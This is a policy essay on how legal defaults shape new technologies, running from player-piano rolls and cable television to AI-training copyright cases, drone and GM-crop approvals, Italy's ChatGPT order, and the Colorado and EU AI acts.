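In 1908 the Supreme Court decided *White-Smith Music Publishing Co. v. Apollo Co.*, a case about player pianos, which play music from perforated paper rolls. Apollo had sold rolls of two songs without paying their publisher. The business was already large, with at least a million rolls made in the United States in 1902. The Court held that a roll was not a "copy" of a song because people could not read the music from it, and left any change in the law to Congress. Roll makers could keep selling rolls without paying, so composers and publishers had to ask Congress for a new law.

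Congress passed a statute in March 1909, about a year later, that gave composers a right over mechanical copies of their music. The right was subject to a compulsory licence, so once a composer had let one company reproduce a song, any other company could do so without permission for two cents a copy. Congress added this limit because the Aeolian Company, the leading roll maker, had signed contracts with many publishers that would have given it exclusive rights to their music.

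The response was fast partly because Congress was already rewriting the copyright statute. Composers such as John Philip Sousa had testified in favour of the new right in 1906. The ruling confirmed that composers would get nothing without a new law, though it probably did not put the issue on the agenda. If the composers had won in court, roll makers without an Aeolian contract would have had to ask Congress for access to the music.

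### Cable television

Congress took much longer to act on cable television. Early cable companies put up tall antennas and sent broadcast programmes by wire to homes with poor reception. In *Fortnightly v. United Artists* (1968), about systems in West Virginia, the Supreme Court held that this did not count as "performing" the programmes under the 1909 act, so the companies owed nothing. The government had suggested a compromise, but the Court declined, saying "That job is for Congress." In *Teleprompter v. CBS* (1974), it applied the same rule to systems that brought in stations from distant cities.

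Film studios and other owners of programmes were well organised, but Congress did not act until it passed the Copyright Act of 1976, which took effect in 1978. It again chose a compulsory licence, which let cable systems retransmit broadcasts without the owners' permission if they paid a fee based on their revenue and the number of distant stations they carried. Between 1968 and 1976, the number of homes with cable had grown from roughly 3 million to roughly 11 million.

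The Federal Communications Commission probably helped to produce this compromise by limiting how many distant stations cable systems could carry. In 1971, cable companies, broadcasters and programme owners agreed on a package that would loosen those limits and include copyright payments. The cable companies had already won in court, so without the limits they would have had more reason to block a bill.

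In both cases the courts favoured the new technology, and Congress later let it continue in return for payment. But neither case proves that courts can reliably provoke legislation. The judges did not write that this was their aim, and people tend to remember the rulings that Congress responded to.

### Statutory hammers

A legislature can also use a penalty default on an agency. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write rules on hazardous waste within 18 months, and the EPA issued the main rules two years late. When Congress amended the act in 1984, it added statutory hammers, which were strict rules that would take effect automatically if the agency missed a deadline. The most important hammers concerned burying waste or otherwise disposing of it on land.

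| Deadline | Subject | If the EPA missed the deadline | What the EPA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 1986 | Businesses that produce small amounts of waste | Minimum requirements in the statute would apply | Issued its rule a week early |
| 8 November 1986 | Solvents and dioxins | A ban on land disposal | Issued its rule the day before |
| 8 August 1988 and 8 June 1989 | The first two-thirds of the other listed wastes | Landfilling could continue under conditions | Set standards for some wastes and left others for later |
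| 8 May 1990 | All remaining listed wastes | A ban on land disposal | Finished its standards on time, then gave companies three more months to comply |

Companies that dispose of waste cheaply normally gain when an agency is slow. Under the hammers, they would lose all access to landfills if the EPA did not finish, so they had a reason to want it to finish. The agency left work undone in 1988 and 1989, when the consequence of missing a deadline was mild. The same amendments told the EPA to revise its test for toxic waste by March 1987 but attached no hammer to that deadline, and the agency finished three years late.

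These comparisons suggest that the strict hammers worked, although the toxicity test may also have been harder to write. A rule that meets its deadline can still be a bad one. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down parts of the 1990 standards, including provisions that let companies treat some wastes by diluting them. A hammer also needs a legislature willing to write the strict rule in advance. Sunset clauses are another way to force a decision.

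### AI training in the US courts

No US statute specifically covers training AI on copyrighted works. Training usually involves copying the works, and AI companies rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the company copied and the effect on its market. Copyright owners have filed over 150 lawsuits against AI companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026).

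In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), a federal judge in California held that Anthropic could train its Claude models on books without the authors' permission, but had no right to download pirated books and keep them in a permanent library. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Authors who object to training itself lost, so they had a reason to go to Congress. The ruling also gave Anthropic a reason to obtain its books legally, which it could do without any new law. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review the ruling on training.

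In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same month, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta, which had trained its Llama models on books from pirate sites. He criticised the authors for offering too little evidence that the training harmed their sales. He also thought that large numbers of AI-written books could harm the market even if none copied a protected work, and that evidence of such harm might decide other cases against AI companies. Authors can therefore hope to win the next lawsuit with better evidence, which weakens their reason to lobby. Thirteen of the *Kadrey* authors asked the judge in June 2026 to let them appeal (MediaPost, *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training*, 2026).

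The copyright owner won in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, whose questions were based on thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. In February 2025 a judge in Delaware held that using 2,243 of the headnotes infringed copyright and was not fair use.

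The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed Thomson Reuters' copyright win over Ross Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) treats the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which Ross used the material for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly. It was the first US appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

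The ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, and gives AI developers some reason to seek a law that permits training. But Ross's search engine only returned passages from existing court opinions, and the court noted that it was not generative AI. The Congressional Research Service therefore thinks the ruling may matter little for chatbots. The Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, is more hopeful. Madigan (2026) wrote for the group in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning also threatens generative AI companies. Authors Alliance, which favours broader fair use, criticised the ruling in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) for protecting the headnotes at all. Ross closed in 2021, so any lobbying for a law permitting training would have to come from larger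 companies.

### Why Congress has not decided

Congress has held hearings and received bills but has not passed a law on AI training. Three weeks after the California rulings, Senator Josh Hawley led a hearing and argued that Congress had to step in (McDermott 2025, *Hawley Says Congress Must Step in to Fix AI Companies’ Mass Theft*). The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena training records to find out whether a company had used their work, and the CLEAR Act would require companies to disclose copyrighted works to the Copyright Office. Other bills would make companies liable for training on some or all copyrighted material. These bills mostly help the side that lost on training in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, as the theory would predict. But senators had already introduced versions of the TRAIN Act and the COPIED Act in 2024, so the rulings did not create the demand for legislation.

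In its March 2026 framework, the White House took the position that AI training does not violate copyright law, but it wants the courts to decide and asked Congress not to do anything that would affect their decision. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the White House also suggested a voluntary licensing system through which copyright owners could negotiate together without breaking antitrust law.

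On 1 September the Justice Department also asked the New York court hearing the combined lawsuits against OpenAI to treat training as fair use. The department argued that paid licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, largely agrees with the brief, which separates training from any infringing text that a model later produces. The Copyright Alliance (2026) replied in its own brief that companies already buy licences for AI training, so unpaid copying harms an existing market.

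Elhauge's theory is hard to apply here because official acts don't clearly show what the government as a whole wants. The Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some training is fair use and some is not, while the Justice Department argues for fair use in general. A judge who decides to prompt Congress to act should probably rule against the AI industry. The industry has the president's support, so a bill allowing training would need only the usual majorities, while a bill protecting authors might need enough votes to override a veto.

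Ruling against the industry could be very costly until the legislature acts, though. US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, and a company may have used millions of works. The cable companies never had to pay for the years before 1978, but an AI company that lost in court could owe damages for models it had already built. Courts don't have to order infringers to stop, so a judge could reduce the harm by letting the company keep using a model while it pays.

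Copyright owners and AI companies can also make their own deals. Large publishers have sold licences to AI companies, and the Copyright Office has recommended letting this market develop without government intervention for now. Licensing lets people work around a bad ruling, but it may also reduce the pressure for legislation, because publishers with a contract need a new law less than individual authors do.

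### The United Kingdom's changes of position

British law has the opposite default. A company that copies copyrighted works in the UK to train a commercial AI model generally needs permission, because the exception for automated analysis covers only non-commercial research. AI developers therefore had to ask for new legislation, and the government twice came close to offering it. In 2022 it planned an exception for any purpose, but dropped it in 2023 after creative industries objected. In December 2024 it proposed an exception for commercial training that would let copyright owners opt out.

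Only 3% of respondents to the consultation backed the opt-out plan, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). The House of Lords used an unrelated data bill to press the government to protect creators, and the bill went back and forth between the two Houses. The government ended the dispute by agreeing to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026).

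In the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers dropped the opt-out plan as their preferred option and promised no reform until they were confident it would work. They cited a lack of evidence and consensus. The consultation had drawn 11,520 responses, mostly from copyright owners and the creative industries, and many used template letters. The responses reflect how well one side had organised, so they don't show what the public as a whole wanted.

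Parliament had forced the government to explain itself but had not obtained a new rule. In October 2026 Caroline Dinenage, chair of the House of Commons culture committee, wrote to a minister that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it would take (*AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked which minister was now responsible for the subject.

The strict British default puts less pressure on AI companies than it seems to, because they can train elsewhere. Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court rejected its remaining argument that the trained model was an infringing copy. Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, but Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* says the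 appeal will leave other questions open.

The UK government expects most AI training to happen in countries with the most permissive rules. British authors therefore also need a new law, even though existing law formally favors them. Some have asked the government to apply UK copyright law to models trained overseas.

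## Forbidding first: bans and approval requirements

One weakness of restrictive defaults is that companies can sometimes avoid them. For example, a company that needs permission under British copyright law to train an AI model in the UK can train it abroad. Other restrictive defaults are harder to avoid, and their success depends on what they cover, who can grant exceptions, what applicants must prove and at whose expense, and what ends the ban.

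### How to build a restrictive default

A ban can cover a whole technology, one use of it or one purpose. A few American states forbid chatbots to provide therapy but let them do almost anything else. A narrow ban does less harm if it turns out to be a mistake, but it is easier to get around. For example, a company might call its therapy chatbot a wellness companion.

The rule also has to settle what happens when the official in charge does nothing. Under a 1938 law, an American drug company could start selling a new medicine 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than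 10,000 children worldwide, but the FDA counted only 17 cases in the United States. Congress reversed the default in 1962, so companies now have to wait for the FDA to approve a drug.

The 1962 law also required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. The EU's AI Act sets a much lower bar for most uses it classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. The provider checks its own system against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and registers the system. Once these duties apply, it will be illegal to sell a system without taking these steps, but no official has to approve the system beforehand.

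Applicants for approval normally pay for the proof that regulators require. Since 1992 American drug companies have also paid fees that fund the FDA's reviewers. The fees have helped the agency decide faster but have given it a reason to keep applicants happy. If no one can profit enough from a product, it may have no applicant. Companies seldom run trials of new uses for unpatented drugs, because competitors could sell the same drug without paying for a trial.

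Some bans lapse unless the legislature renews them, as Congress does each year with its ban on funding research that destroys human embryos. Others end when an agency writes a general rule for the activity. If a ban does neither, its opponents have to win a vote to lift it, as they did in some American cities that had banned police use of facial recognition.

### Arguments for and against

The main argument for forbidding first is that some harm is permanent. Doctors stopped prescribing thalidomide once they knew what it did, but that could not help the children it had already injured.

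A restrictive default also makes the people who know most about a product provide evidence of its safety. For decades, the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 instead put the burden on the regulator, letting about 60,000 existing chemicals stay on the market unless the EPA could show that they posed an unreasonable risk. Manufacturers therefore had little reason to collect data that might help the agency. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, but a federal appeals court struck most of it down in 1991. In 2024 the agency banned the last type of asbestos that American companies still imported. The EU, by contrast, has since 2007 required companies to register safety data before they sell a chemical in quantity. Like chemical manufacturers, AI developers know far more than any regulator about their own products, including their training data and internal tests.

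Opponents of forbidding first reply that officials have more to fear from a wrong approval than from a needless ban. An official who approves a dangerous drug must answer to victims and journalists, but almost nobody complains to one who delays a good drug. Even a conscientious regulator may therefore be too strict. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs marketed each year, and that patients had lost more than they gained. Other economists replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries too, so the law probably caused only part of the decline.

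A complete ban can prevent the research that would justify lifting it. Exemptions reduce this problem because the people who receive them produce evidence. But that evidence may be misleading if the first applicants are unusually careful and well funded.

Finally, a ban may simply move the activity elsewhere, especially if it covers an online product. This objection is much weaker for a ban on how local police or hospitals use AI, since they cannot move.

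### Commercial drones in the United States

In the United States, commercial drones started under a restrictive default that an agency set without a new statute. On 13 February 2007, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, published a notice of policy, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007). Under the policy, nobody could fly an unmanned aircraft in the national airspace without specific authority, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association in *UAVs must straighten up and fly right, FAA says* (2007). The association represents private pilots and had been pressing the FAA to keep unregulated drones away from them.

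The rules depended on who was flying and why. Government bodies could apply for individual authorisations, and the FAA had granted more than 50 in two years, according to the aviation news site AVweb (2007). Hobbyists could keep flying model aircraft under older guidance. Companies needed an experimental certificate, which did not allow them to fly for hire. A hobbyist could therefore photograph a house from a small drone for fun, but not for a paying estate agent.

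Whether drone operators were paid was a poor indicator of risk, and professionals may well have been more careful than hobbyists. Pilots reported 238 drone sightings to the FAA in 2014 and more than 650 in 2015 by early August, when few companies yet had permission to fly drones.

The policy's legal force was also uncertain. The FAA fined Raphael Pirker $10,000 for flying a small drone over the University of Virginia in 2011 to make a promotional video. In March 2014 a judge at the National Transportation Safety Board threw out the fine, partly because a policy notice does not bind the public. The full board reversed the ruling eight months later, holding that a drone is an aircraft under existing regulations, and Pirker settled for $1,100.

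In February 2012, five years after the FAA's policy, Congress told the agency to bring civilian drones safely into the national airspace by 30 September 2015 and to write a rule for small ones. It also ordered six test ranges, which the Congressional Research Service report *Pilotless Drones* (Elias 2012) describes. This sequence fits the theory that a default should burden the side that is better at lobbying, since the policy hurt drone makers, a growing industry that could ask Congress for help. The sequence doesn't prove the theory, because the military's success with drones would have drawn Congress's attention anyway.

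Section 333 of the 2012 law let the FAA allow some flights before the general rule was ready. Applicants had to describe their aircraft, their planned flights and their precautions. On 25 September 2014 the FAA granted the first exemptions to six film and television companies, which had to use certified pilots and film on closed sets. In 2015 it began to fast-track applications that resembled earlier ones. It had granted more than 1,000 exemptions by August 2015 and more than 5,000 by the time the general rule took effect on 29 August 2016.

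The general rule let anyone who passed a written test fly a drone commercially if it weighed less than 55 pounds and stayed within sight and normally below 400 feet. By the end of 2017 more than 70,000 people had been certified. The exemptions had therefore met only a small part of the demand. They gave the FAA experience with real flights, but it seems unlikely that the agency needed to grant 5,000 exemptions before it could write a general rule.

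The delay pushed some activity abroad. In 2015 Amazon tested delivery drones in Canada after waiting months for American permission, which came for a model it had already stopped using. A drone industry association estimated that each year of delay cost the United States more than $10 billion, although its members stood to gain from faster approval. The number of accidents the ban prevented is unknown.

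The ban also did little for people whose main worry was surveillance. EPIC (2015), a privacy group, challenged the FAA's proposed rule for small drones in a federal appeals court because the rule left privacy out. The court dismissed the case in 2016 on procedural grounds. An agency that forbids an activity under its safety powers will probably lift the ban once it thinks the activity is safe, even if other objections remain.

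### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

The EU halted approvals of genetically modified (GM) crops without passing a ban. A 1990 directive required companies to obtain approval before selling a GM product, and officials approved 18 products up to October 1998, then stopped. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The EU adopted those rules in 2003 and approved a GM sweetcorn for import in May 2004.

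The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had operated a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003 and had caused "undue delay" in 24 of the 27 applications the panel examined. It also found that six member states had banned products the EU had already approved without proper risk assessments to support the bans. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval at all. WTO members can therefore keep an approval requirement, but they have to process applications without undue delay.

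The ruling changed little for European farmers. The EU has approved dozens of GM crops for food and animal feed, and its livestock eat large amounts of GM soya from the Americas. But its farmers can grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, and they grow it mainly in Spain and Portugal.

In 2001 the company Pioneer applied to sell another maize for cultivation. In 2013 the EU's General Court held that the European Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. The following February, 19 of the 28 member governments opposed approval, and the maize never reached farmers. In 2015 the EU let member states prohibit cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy, and 17 countries and four regions used this power within months.

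In the worked example, a ban could be valuable if other people established the facts and the regulator then lifted the ban on safe products. The EU could learn from farms in North America. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed hundreds of studies and found no good evidence that GM foods were less safe to eat than others. But the chance that the EU would lift its restrictions on cultivation (s in the example) was very low, because few officials lost anything by leaving them in place and many voters supported them.

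Some of the opposition had little to do with food safety. Opponents worried about weeds that herbicides no longer kill and about farmers depending on a few seed companies. Europeans could also eat cheap imported products without growing GM crops. But the halt weakened European research, and applications for field trials fell by about three quarters between 1998 and 2001.

In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the GM rules also cover crops made by gene editing, a newer technique that can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. The directive exempted older methods of causing mutations, such as radiation, because they had a long safety record. The old requirement therefore became the default for a technique that its drafters had never considered.

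Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in December 2025 on a more permissive law. Gene-edited plants that could also have arisen through conventional breeding will be exempt from most GM rules once a national authority has checked that they qualify. Plants that tolerate herbicides will not qualify, and plants with more extensive changes will still need full approval. Companies cannot use the new rules until two years after the law enters into force, so in December 2026 they still need GM approval for a gene-edited crop. By the time the exemption applies, European plant breeders will have spent about ten years under the 2018 ruling.

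### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority acted much faster. On 30 March 2023, it ordered OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It found that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, had no adequate legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. The authority used its existing powers under EU data protection law. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

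Two weeks later the authority published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users to confirm their age. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April with most of these changes in place, and had more time to introduce a proper age-verification system. In December 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million for the original violations, and OpenAI said it would challenge the fine.

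In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) measured how the ban affected programmers' output. They followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that get around internet blocks also rose in Italy. The ban apparently disrupted these programmers' work only briefly, but the study could not show whether the new privacy measures were worth the disruption.

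The order worked because OpenAI could quickly meet the conditions and wanted to return to the Italian market. In January 2025 the same authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after DeepSeek had replied that European law did not apply to it. A regulator has much less leverage over a company that is willing to ignore it.

### Colorado's two acts

Colorado's 2024 act was the first broad AI law passed by any American state. It covered "high-risk" systems that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or give them a loan. The act required companies to do substantial work before using these systems, but it was not a full restrictive default because they did not need anyone's permission. Companies had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management programme, assess each system's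 impact and report discrimination to the state attorney general, as the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon explains in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with reservations, and political leaders soon called for changes. The legislature twice failed to agree on any changes and instead moved the act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and the federal Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. They argued that the act violated developers' freedom of speech by forcing them to adopt the state's views on diversity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

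On 27 April the federal court in Colorado temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing the act, without ruling on whether it was constitutional. The *Minute Order* (2026) granted a joint request from xAI and the attorney general, and it also covers any replacement the legislature passed in the same session.

Lawmakers introduced *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaces Colorado's AI law, on 1 May, and the Senate passed it on 7 May, as the law firm Proskauer reported in *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. The bill drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when they use an automated system to help make an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can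 then correct wrong data and ask a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, companies normally get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the work, assuming it would take less than half of one employee's time.

In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC objected that the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements and exempted many industries most likely to use such systems. Businesses had asked for clearer duties, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon noted that many had probably already adopted procedures that the new law no longer requires. Colorado's older discrimination laws still apply to decisions companies make with AI.

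Enforcement of the new law may also start later than its text suggests. The attorney general cannot act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, so companies would face no penalty under the law for them. Under the order's timetable, xAI has yet to argue that request. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), calculated that xAI had to file it by 11 June 2026. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) puts the deadline 28 days after the attorney general finishes writing rules under the new law, which fits the order's wording better. On that reading, if the rules are final in late December, xAI can wait until late January to file.

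The attorney general must adopt the rules by 1 January, according to the state's page on its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. One dispute is over who must prove that a system influenced a decision. Under the October draft, officials would presume influence if the person deciding saw the system's output and reached the same result. The company could rebut this presumption, for example with records showing that the person independently reviewed the evidence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that a trained reviewer may simply agree with an accurate system. That is true, but a rejected applicant usually cannot see how the company made its decision, while the company can keep records of it.

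The Chamber also asked for 12 more months before the duties apply. The attorney general had promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and that promise would not bind later enforcement decisions. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

### The European Union's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act gave companies two years to prepare for its duties on most high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies planned to follow technical standards to show that they complied, but the standards were late. Regulation 2026/1744, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It postponed the duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as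 medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

The European Commission wanted the duties to start only after it confirmed that the standards and other compliance tools were ready. Parliament and the member states rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Fixed dates are easier to plan for and prevent a slow standards body from delaying the law indefinitely, although legislators can still postpone it again.

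The delay will have effects after 2027. If a company lawfully sells a high-risk system before the duties start, it can keep selling that model without meeting them as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool that would have needed checks in September 2026 can therefore reach the market without them and stay there. Many companies will probably lose this exemption eventually because they update their software often, but the exemption still gives them a reason to launch early.

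### What happens before the start date

The same regulation that postponed the high-risk duties added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It gave companies about four months to prepare and did not exempt systems already on the market. Minnesota passed a similar ban in May 2026 by 197 votes to 1. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban was due to start. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) refused emergency relief, partly because xAI had waited so long. It refused again in September, emphasising the state's interest in preventing harm that xAI did not dispute, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

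| Rule | Adopted or in force | Planned start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act | May 2024 | February 2026 | Postponed, then replaced |
| EU duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2024 | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| EU duties on high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2024 | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | August 2024 | August 2025 | Started on time, but enforcement powers came a year later |
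| EU bans on listed practices | August 2024 | February 2025 | Started on time |
| Minnesota's ban on sexual deepfake tools | May 2026 | August 2026 | Started on time |
| EU ban on sexual deepfake tools | July 2026 | December 2026 | Kept its start date |

The rules with the longest delays before taking effect were the ones that were postponed. This doesn't prove that long delays cause postponement, because lawmakers gave more time to the broad rules that companies found hardest to follow. Narrow bans on conduct that few people defend need no technical standards, and they would probably have taken effect on schedule after a longer delay too.

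Still, a long delay gives the rule's opponents several chances to change it. Companies can estimate their compliance costs and lobby against the rule, while the people it would protect rarely organise. Companies can also cite every late standard as a reason to wait. The statutory hammers on land disposal of waste put pressure on the EPA because Congress kept its dates, whereas European legislators moved theirs.

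A delayed ban is therefore a permissive default until it starts, and it may remain one if legislators postpone it. In the worked example, full use of a new product is worth −2 on average in each period. Suppose a ban is due to start in the second period, and use in the first period shows whether the product is harmful. Let q be the chance that the ban starts on time. If the ban starts on time, the regulator lifts it for a safe product with probability s, so the second period is worth 7s on average. If legislators postpone the ban regardless of the evidence, the second period is worth −2 again. The expected total is −2 + q × 7s − 2 × (1 − q) = −4 + q × (7s + 2). An immediate ban that produces no evidence is worth 0, so if s is 0.9, the delayed ban is better only when q exceeds about 0.48.

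Colorado's experience was worse than this formula suggests in one way, because legislators revised the act before it took effect. The state gave up the stricter duties without learning whether they would reduce discrimination or how much they would cost. Meanwhile, companies were already using AI in hiring and lending without having to publish impact assessments or explain each rejection. On the other hand, the legislature corrected what it saw as a mistake before any company had to comply. If the 2024 duties were too heavy, the delay saved companies more than it cost them.

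Lawmakers who want both time to prepare and evidence could start with a small part of a rule. Colorado could have required impact assessments from a few large employers in 2025 and waited to see the results before extending the requirement to others.

### A ban that Congress would have to lift

The AI uses hardest to correct later may be the government's own. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that Congress forbid the executive branch to use AI for certain purposes until Congress approves each system. These purposes might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military operations inside the United States. O'Keefe argues that human officials limit abuse because they fear prosecution, have consciences and can refuse illegal orders, but that perfectly obedient AI systems could replace them.

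O'Keefe compares the ban to the Posse Comitatus Act, which forbids the use of the army for domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution authorises it. Under his plan, Congress would approve the testing of AI systems in advance, and probably also the use of narrow ones, which are unlikely to replace officials on a large scale. Agencies could then develop a system with generous public funding and submit test results, planned safeguards and a list of permitted users. Congress would negotiate changes and pass an ordinary law allowing that system, perhaps with a sunset clause. Officials who knowingly broke the ban, and companies that knowingly helped them, could face criminal penalties.

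The government, which knows most about its own systems and wants to use them, would have to produce the proof and persuade Congress. Congress would only have to judge a specific system, which is easier than writing rules in advance for every possible one. O'Keefe also wants a new office of technical experts who work for Congress, so that members do not have to rely on the agencies' account.

He acknowledges that a divided Congress might fail to approve useful systems. Under current Senate rules, 41 senators could usually block an approval, even if most members of Congress and the president supported it. The ban could then last for years even if no one had decided that a particular system was dangerous, much as European governments kept out GM crops by not approving them. Agencies are already adopting AI, and Congress would first have to enact the ban, which the president could veto.

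Congress could reduce the risk of deadlock by guaranteeing a vote within a set number of days, as it has done for some trade agreements. A majority could still reject a system, but a minority could no longer block it by delaying the vote.

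## Permitting first: general law without prior approval

Under a permissive default, a product stays on the market while the government delays, whereas O'Keefe's plan for government AI would keep a system out of use during a delay. General law still applies. A patient harmed by a chatbot's medical advice can sue for negligence. The FTC can bring a deception case if the company exaggerated what the chatbot can do, and an employer whose hiring program screens out older applicants may have broken discrimination law.

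A legislature can add duties to disclose or report without requiring approval before release. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but it gives no official the power to block a release.

### Silence, enforcement discretion and removal of rules

An activity is often legal because nobody has decided anything about it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no federal statute specifically addressed chatbots. General law applied in full, but nobody knew how courts would interpret it.

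Enforcement discretion, such as the FDA's for low-risk health apps, gives companies more certainty than silence, though only until the agency changes its mind.

Governments can also remove rules. In January 2025 President Trump revoked a 2023 order by President Biden that required developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. General law still applied to those developers. Congress went further in 1996 with Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. This gives websites more freedom than a permissive default would, because someone harmed by a post usually cannot sue the site under older law.

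Legislative inaction can also leave some uses of AI prohibited, because many older rules assume that a human is in charge. ICLE gives the example of the FAA's rule that a pilot must hold a medical certificate, which a computer cannot get. Lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit, which is difficult if they use a model that is hard to interpret. ICLE wants agencies to waive or rewrite such rules. It also wants Congress to override state laws on how companies design and train AI models, so its proposal goes well beyond leaving existing law alone.

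### The case for general law

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should normally be free to try new technologies, and that those who want to stop them should have to show serious harm. He thinks that if policymakers plan around the worst cases, the best ones will never happen. His main example is the internet, where Americans could start online businesses in the 1990s without a licence. But Section 230 also helped those businesses, so their success doesn't show what general law alone would have produced.

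In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes a similar argument about AI. Courts have long applied old principles to new machines. In 1983, for example, a Georgia court allowed a repair shop to hold a phone company liable for a directory that misprinted its slogan "Get it in gear" as "Get it in rear". Dickinson reasons that an AI company should likewise be liable for a false and damaging statement if it designed its chatbot badly or kept publishing the statement after learning it was false.

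In May 2025 a Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law to a false ChatGPT answer about Mark Walters, a radio host. It ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its AI falsely linked him to the 2021 riot at the US Capitol, but Meta settled, so the case set no precedent.

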